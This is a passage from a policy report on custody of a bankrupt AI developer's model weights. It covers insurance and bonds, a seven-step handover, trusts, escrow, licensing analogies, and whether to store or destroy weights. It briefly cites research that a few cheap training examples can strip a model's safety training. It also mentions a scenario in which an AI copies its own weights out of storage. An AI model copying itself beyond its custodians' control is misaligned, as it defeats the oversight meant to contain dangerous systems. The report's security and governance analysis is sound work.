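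Trout used to think the main reason to require AI insurance was that companies might be unable to pay court judgments against them, but he changed his mind after looking at their finances in mid-2025. He took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, though several start-ups probably could not. The largest start-ups have grown enormously since then, which strengthens his point about the leading companies. He now puts more weight on the race for customers and on founders' overconfidence, because an insurance premium would make a company pay every year for a danger it might otherwise ignore.

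Whether an insurance requirement did any good would depend on its details. Trout warns against a broad rule that makes many AI companies buy around $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Under such a rule, insurers would compete on price, exclude the worst dangers and wait to see what happened. The largest companies would use a "captive", an insurance company that they own and that covers only them. A captive has much the same weakness as a coal company's self-bond, because the money meant to protect the public from a business comes from that same business.

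He would instead require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let them use captives. On his evidence, some insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but hardly anyone would sell much more than $500 million. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a pool if the developers refused. A mutual could borrow engineers from its member companies, which have most of the relevant expertise.

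Shavell identified the main danger in making such insurance compulsory. If the insurer can't see how careful a company is, a fully insured company may take less care than one that risks losing everything it owns. An insurer that can see this and charges accordingly gives the company a reason to take proper care. Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to judge each AI company's technology. They could still refuse cover to a company without specific protections, much as cyber insurers now require customers to use more than a password to log in, and charge more to companies that deploy their models more widely, which would at least discourage the riskiest growth.

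Insurance has another weakness if the developer fails. Liability policies usually last a year, and many cover only claims made during that year. If someone used a bankrupt developer's stolen weights in an attack two years after the bankruptcy, the policy would probably have lapsed. The law could require developers to buy cover in advance for the five years after they close. At Trout's prices, $300 million of cover for that period would cost $90 million to $150 million, several times the $26.7 million needed to guard the weights for the same five years. An insurer that sold this cover would have a strong reason to pay for guarding the weights itself.

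### Insurers' AI exclusions

Existing insurance policies will rarely fill the gap. According to Trout, they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include several of the worst harms a model might help someone cause. More insurers have also begun to exclude AI risks from general business policies. An ordinary liability policy would therefore give a regulator little evidence that a developer is covered for the harm its model might cause.

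These exclusions are a serious objection to compulsory catastrophe insurance, because developers cannot buy insurance that nobody sells. If the requirement began before a mutual or pool existed, either developers would have to stop work or the regulator would have to suspend enforcement. The exclusions matter much less for a wind-down bond, because the surety would guarantee a fixed amount of security and record-keeping work and would owe nothing to the victims of an attack.

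### Small developers

Financial requirements can shut out companies that should be allowed to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but is so unlikely to do so that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude someone able and willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) later points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance can also exclude companies with few assets.

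The Texas drillers who left the industry had the worst records, which suggests that a bond requirement does not exclude companies at random. But a new AI developer has no record, and a surety may refuse it simply because it is new. The regulator could accept a smaller bond from a developer that agreed to have its weights deleted soon after it failed. It could also exempt models that pose little danger, including those whose weights are already public, because a bond could not pay to make the weights secret again.

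Catastrophe insurance would be a greater burden. At Trout's prices, even $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which a large developer could afford but many start-ups could not. Trout would require insurance only from a few frontier companies, and suggests that if smaller ones were included, the amount required could depend on how much they used their models. This would make the rule affordable, but a small company can hold very dangerous weights, especially if it bought them cheaply from a bankrupt developer.

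### When the surety asks for its money back

Because a surety expects the company to repay it, its contract often lets it demand collateral when the company weakens. A developer running out of cash might have to deposit the full $26.7 million, about what Character.AI was losing every three months before its sale. The demand could cause the bankruptcy that the bond was meant to prepare for. If the developer refused, the surety might cancel the bond, and the regulator would lose its guarantee just before needing it.

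Regulators create the same problem when they demand bonds too late. Officials in several states can require larger bonds as a company's wells stop producing, according to Capital & Main, but by then the wells are earning less. A regulator may also hesitate to ask for fear of being blamed if the company closes.

The bond could require the surety to give 90 days' notice before cancelling, and let the regulator collect the full amount if the developer had not found a replacement by then. The notice would also warn the regulator that the surety, which has access to the developer's accounts, was worried. Sureties would charge more for a bond that was hard to cancel, and might still want some collateral at the start, when a healthy developer could more easily provide it.

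A developer could rely less on the surety by paying about $5.3 million a year into a trust fund, starting when it releases the model. The bond would cover the full $26.7 million at first and shrink as the fund grew. After five years, the fund could pay for the whole wind-down. If the developer safely deleted the model while still in business, it would get the money back.

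## Who could take custody of the weights and records, and under what rules?

A bond can fund the guarding of a failed developer's model, but no US law designates a custodian. An independent trust is probably the best long-term custodian, as long as the cloud host freezes the files first and a regulator can block an unsafe sale. General Motors' polluted factories went to a similar trust after the company's bankruptcy. The licensing rules for radioactive materials show how a regulator can keep track of a hazard while its owner is insolvent.

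### A handover in seven steps

Few proposals deal with handing over AI models. thezvi suggested that others take over Anthropic's weights but did not include a procedure. The steps below are this report's own combination of ordinary security practice and ideas from the nuclear and hospital rules, not an existing standard.

1. The developer's engineers list every copy of the weights. Besides the servers that answer users, they check backups, test machines, partners' systems and the snapshots that developers save during training. A file's digital fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from its contents, helps them find exact duplicates. A compressed copy has a different fingerprint and may be a quarter of the size, so the engineers also have to read the download logs.
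2. The engineers and the cloud host freeze access on the same day, before anyone who hears about the search can take a copy. They block downloads, cancel old logins and switch off any setting that deletes logs automatically. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* suggests a direct line to cloud operators, so that they can physically shut down a model's hardware in an emergency. The custodian could take over that line.
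3. The custodian takes over the administrator accounts and encryption keys, then encrypts the weights again with a new key, because a former employee may have kept an old one. Nobody should hold the new key alone. Engineers can split it among three holders so that any two can unlock the file. One method treats the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line. With the right arithmetic, one point alone reveals nothing.
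4. The trustee and the custodian decide whether the service stays up, which it should do only while someone is monitoring it. *Deployment Corrections* warns of legal risk if a developer's contracts do not let it withdraw a model, so those contracts need the right wording before the developer fails. Customers that use the model for safety-critical work may need a few weeks to switch to a substitute.
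5. The engineers copy the incident log and evaluation record to separate storage before anyone wipes a server. They include everything needed to repeat the tests, and they record each file's fingerprint so that a court can later tell whether anyone has altered it. Someone who ran the tests writes down what the results mean.
6. The custodian names a person to receive incident reports and forwards the developer's old addresses to that person. Reports may keep arriving after the service closes, from researchers or from customers with their own copies. The contact needs access to the log and the authority to warn other customers.
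7. A regulator or judge decides whether to store, transfer or destroy the weights. Until then the custodian keeps them offline. The decision needs a deadline, perhaps 90 days, because otherwise the weights will simply stay in storage without anyone having chosen that.

Much of this depends on people who know the system, so it has to begin before the company misses a payroll.

### General Motors' old factories

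General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy left behind 89 properties in 14 states that needed environmental work. In October 2010 the federal government, the states and the St. Regis Mohawk Tribe agreed to put them in a trust called RACER (Revitalizing Auto Communities Environmental Response), according to EPA's *Building an Environmental Response Trust* (2024). The trust received $773 million, including nearly $500 million for clean-up, and was the largest environmental trust in US history at the time.

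Because the negotiators did not yet know how badly many of the sites were polluted, they included a $68 million cushion that the trust could spend at any property with unexpected costs. New problems included PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, which RACER found in the groundwater at a former Delco plant in 2017, EPA reports.

RACER also had to find new owners for the land. The settlement let agencies promise buyers not to sue them over existing contamination. With this protection, a car enthusiast bought an 87-acre site in Pontiac, Michigan, and turned it into garages and an entertainment venue for collectors.

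RACER started with about 7,000 acres. It has completed 98 transactions covering more than 5,000 of them and obtained regulatory closure on 58 formerly contaminated parcels, according to its press release in TNCP News, *RACER Trust a Catalyst for More Than 72,000 Jobs*. In the release, RACER counts 83 original locations in 13 states, fewer than EPA does. RACER also credits its work and the redeveloped sites with 72,630 jobs, but some of those employers would presumably have opened elsewhere, so the land sales and closures are better evidence that the trust did its job.

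RACER was funded while the federal government was spending around $80 billion to rescue the car industry. The Treasury therefore took part in the negotiations, and RACER's funding was less than 1% of what the government was spending on the rescue. A failed AI developer will rarely have a rescuer with that much money. Exide's trust had far less and could soon do little more than own its site.

Regulators also helped keep RACER affordable. *An Experiment in Site Remediation* explains that they agreed at the start that the sites would be cleaned only to the standard for industrial use, a decision they normally leave until later. An AI regulator could similarly limit a trust's costs by agreeing in advance which models the trust may delete and how long it must keep the others.

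An AI trust could own the weights and records, and the regulator would have the right to enforce the trust's duties. If the bankruptcy court approved the transfer, the developer's creditors could not later demand the files back. Unlike RACER, the trust should not have a duty to find buyers. A clean factory site is usually safer with a new owner than empty, but selling weights adds another company that might lose them. The trust should need the regulator's approval for any sale, and its managers' pay should not depend on sales.

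RACER, the trust that took over former GM factories, opened almost 22 months after GM filed for bankruptcy. That delay was acceptable for factories, but a model could not be left on an unattended server for that long, so developers or a regulator would have to create an AI trust in advance. One trust with a secure facility and a small permanent staff could serve several companies. If a developer failed, its bond would pay for the extra work.

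### What software escrow covers

Businesses already use escrow agents to protect against a software supplier's failure. The supplier deposits its source code, the version that programmers can read and change, with the agent, and the contract lists the events that let the customer collect it. These events usually include the supplier closing or ending support for the product. For an extra fee, the agent may check that the deposit is complete by building a working program from it. Agreements for cloud software can also cover the passwords and instructions the customer would need to keep the service running.

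Customer escrow is meant to keep the customer in business by giving it a copy of the technology, so it is a poor way to protect secret weights. If 40 customers each had this right, one bankruptcy could put 40 more copies in the hands of companies that had never planned to guard them. The trustee might be unable to stop this, because Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets customers keep their rights to licensed technology, also bars the trustee from interfering with a contractual right to get that technology from someone else.

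Customers could then change the model as well as run it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which ten specially designed training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. A customer that simply wants fewer refusals could weaken its model's safety training without intending any harm.

A safer contract would release the weights only to an approved custodian and give customers a period of continued service. The escrow agent could also hold one share of a split encryption key instead of the weights, so thieves would have no extra copy to steal. Ordinary escrow suits the evaluation record much better than the weights, provided the regulator has the right to collect the record. The developer would have to update the deposit with every new model, and the agent should occasionally have someone repeat a test to check that the instructions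 still work.

### Comparing the possible custodians

| Custodian | Security | Money | Independence | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodial trust | Depends on the staff and facility it can afford | Fixed fund, which may run out | High, if it earns nothing from a sale | Owns the files; cannot search other companies' systems |
| Private escrow agent | Used to storing files, but perhaps not against state-backed thieves | Fees, which stop with the developer unless it paid in advance | Fairly high, though customers may pay its fees | Only what its contract gives it |
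| Government body | Best information about attackers; quality varies by agency | Public budget | Independent of creditors, but may want to use the model | Can order searches and deletion if legislators allow it |
| Another developer | Probably the best at running and protecting models | Large, but exposed to the same downturn | Low, because it competes with the failed company | Only what a contract or court order gives it |
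| Cloud host | Already protects many of the copies | Storage is cheap; specialist staff are not | Low if the developer owes it money or it sells its own models | Controls its own servers only |

Governments are better able to guard the weights against the most capable thieves because they have classified threat intelligence that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers lack. But a government may want the model for itself. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum discussion, predicts that if a frontier company closed, the US government would demand its weights, chips and research for national security reasons. The agency that guards the weights should therefore have no use for them itself, and should need a judge's permission to run them. Other countries might still distrust the arrangement.

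Another developer could take over fastest because it already has secure servers and people who understand models, but it would learn how a rival built its product. A court could require it to keep the files in a separate locked system with an outside auditor. That would be hard to sustain for years, so this option makes more sense as an emergency arrangement lasting a few weeks.

The cloud host is in the best position to act on the first day of a bankruptcy. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models, and Builder.ai owed money to two of them. A host that is also a creditor may prefer a quick sale, so it should not decide what happens to the weights.

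These weaknesses suggest splitting the job. One possible arrangement, original to this report, uses the three-way key. The host would freeze its copies of the weights, send one to the trust, and delete the rest under supervision. The trust, an escrow agent and the regulator would each hold one share of the key. The trust could not unlock the weights alone, and if it ran out of money, the regulator and the agent could recover them without it. The trust would also handle incident reports and keep the records under a separate key, because it would need to read them regularly.

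### Radioactive materials and the duty to give notice

Hospitals, factories and laboratories need a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or their state to hold many radioactive materials. The federal rule in eCFR's *Terms and conditions of licenses* requires a licence holder to notify the NRC in writing immediately after a bankruptcy filing involving the holder, its parent or an affiliate. Nobody may transfer control of the licence, even indirectly, without the NRC's written consent. An application for consent must show that the new holder has the necessary skill and money, and explain how it will guarantee the cost of closing the site.

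*Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses* (Beardsley, Chidakel and colleagues, 2016) explains how the NRC applies these rules. A bankrupt licence holder must still meet every requirement. The NRC wants to know that the materials and sensitive computer networks are secure and that trained staff will stay. A new holder must accept the old one's commitments or describe its own programme for complying. It must also deal with any unresolved problems that inspectors have found.

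The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will not approve a transfer or end a licence until the records on decommissioning, public radiation doses and waste disposal have gone to the new holder or to the NRC. Of the NRC's rules, this one is the most useful for AI. A licence also stays in force past its expiry date until the NRC ends it in writing, so a company cannot escape its duties by letting the licence expire.

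Similar rules would close several gaps in California's SB 53. A buyer that had never trained a model would need approval before receiving the weights, and the evaluation record and incident log would have to be transferred with them. The regulator could keep a list of approved custodians for cases with no suitable buyer. The NRC says it can sometimes help a licence holder transfer or dispose of its material, which is more practical than ordering an insolvent company to find its own solution.

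A bankrupt company may have no staff left to meet its licence obligations, which is one reason the NRC makes some licence holders guarantee closure costs in advance. Notice after a bankruptcy filing would also come late for an AI model, because the security team may have left months earlier. An AI rule could require the developer to notify the regulator when it misses a payment to its cloud host or dismisses much of its security staff. The regulator would have to keep the notice confidential, because news of it could drive away customers and the remaining engineers. The regulator would also have to work faster than the NRC, which allows 30 days for public comment before it decides on a transfer.

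Developers would probably object that licensing is too burdensome for software, and most models do not justify it. A legislature could limit the requirement to unreleased or closed models that have shown specific dangerous abilities. This would exempt most small companies, but developers would have some reason not to test for those abilities unless the law required testing.

### Living wills for banks

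The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest US banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without causing a wider financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans and can reject any they do not find credible. In April 2016 they jointly rejected plans from five of the eight most important US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. That December, they found Wells Fargo's revised plan still inadequate and restricted the bank's expansion until it fixed the problems.

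An AI developer's plan could name the custodian, list the copies of each model, and identify the engineers and contracts needed for the handover. The regulator should test the plan, because a convincing plan can still fail. An outside team could arrive without warning and have 48 hours to account for every copy, take over the keys, and repeat one test from the evaluation record. If the team failed, the regulator could require a larger bond or delay the developer's next release.

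Officials might not follow the plan in a crisis. Swiss regulators had prepared for the failure of Credit Suisse, but when the bank was collapsing in March 2023, the government arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. An AI regulator might also prefer to let a rival absorb a failing developer, since that is quick and keeps the staff together. The preparation would still help, because the rival would need the list of copies and the keys.

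### Should the custodian store the weights or destroy them?

Victims may need the model as evidence. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, running the same version again could help show whether the answer was a rare accident or a fault the developer should have found. Logs cannot fully replace the model, because they cover only what users asked. Researchers could also use the weights to study why a failure occurred, and investigators could compare them with a suspicious model to check whether it came from a stolen copy.

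Anthropic promised to preserve its models partly because they might have interests. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on AI welfare, argues that storing the weights would probably do little for the models themselves. It compares this to keeping a dead person's DNA, which would not bring that person back. On that view, evidence and research are better reasons for a custodian to keep a model.

The case for destruction is strongest when a model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a company discovering after release that its model is extremely good at building biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. He argues that keeping the weights could then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out. Old test results may therefore mislead custodians, since a model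 that looked harmless when its developer failed may prove dangerous once people have learned how to get more out of it.

*Model weight preservation* calls this argument fairly compelling, and says a promise to keep weights would probably be more credible if it included exceptions for safety. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested a compromise in which researchers would study the dangerous model in an offline facility and delete it on a fixed date.

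The date the weights are destroyed matters because the risk of theft accumulates. If, for illustration, thieves had a 1% chance each year of stealing a stored model, the chance of theft would be about 5% over five years and 26% over 30. The value of the evidence usually falls over the same period, as lawsuits end and researchers move on to newer models. A reasonable default would be to store the weights offline until the deadline for filing related lawsuits has passed, then destroy them unless a court or regulator finds a specific reason to wait. A model with extreme abilities might need to be destroyed within weeks, after investigators had run the tests they needed.

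It is hard to prove that a model's weights have been destroyed. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once other governments know a model exists, it may be infeasible to convince them that every copy is gone, even if that is true. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 or more specialised chips, but a few can run it, so a hidden copy would remain useful. A custodian can prove that it still has a file by answering mathematical challenges that require the file's contents, but no such test can show that no other copy exists.

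A bankruptcy court can accept weaker evidence than the rival governments Barnett is concerned with, which may deliberately deceive each other. The court could ask for a list of copies that matches the download logs, sworn statements from the engineers who had access, and confirmation from each host that it has erased its backups. An outside engineer could check a sample of the machines. These checks would make a forgotten copy much less likely, but they would do little about a copy that an employee had secretly taken. The FTC's model-destruction orders have the same limitation.

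The custodian should keep the incident log and evaluation record after it destroys the weights. If a stolen copy appeared later, the authorities could use the old test results to learn what it could do. The custodian could also keep a cryptographic hash of the weights file, which would identify an exact copy without helping anyone rebuild the model. A set of the model's answers to unusual questions might help identify an altered copy. Patient-record rules require a bankrupt hospital's trustee to report how it destroyed the files, but a short report would not be enough for an AI model.

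### Models that anyone can download

None of these custodians can recover weights that the developer has already published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely, and that licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence, for example, banned military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes. Monitoring is also hard because, as Gomes points out, free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where a cloud host cannot check how they are used.

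No one can therefore keep custody of the published version's weights, though the failed developer may still have unreleased versions that need protection. The remaining work is mostly communication. Someone has to receive fault reports, publish warnings and release fixes. Users can decline a fix, and the old version will still be available, but a company using the model in its product has good reason to update it. Özcan and colleagues describe research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, so clear instructions may prevent some harm even if they do not stop criminals.

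A custodian should take over the developer's website and its account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If the web address expired, a stranger could buy it and offer a malicious file as an official update. The custodian also needs any private key the developer used to sign its releases, because users rely on that signature to tell a real fix from a fake. Without a custodian, Hugging Face could mark the model as unsupported and display known warnings, but it could not write a fix for a model it did not build.

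The evaluation record can be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because so many people may be using it. The custodian should publish the results that help users protect themselves, but share methods for getting dangerous information from the model only with regulators and trusted researchers. It should also keep the training records, which may be the only way to trace a fault that appears in many adapted versions.

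This work is hard to fund because a published model may bring in no income. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, would make developers strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from weights they release. The liability would last for five years after release. The bill would also make each frontier developer in the chain responsible for the whole harm, so if the original developer had failed, a victim could sue another frontier developer that had adapted the model. This would give the surviving companies a reason to pay for warnings and fixes, at least until the five years ended.
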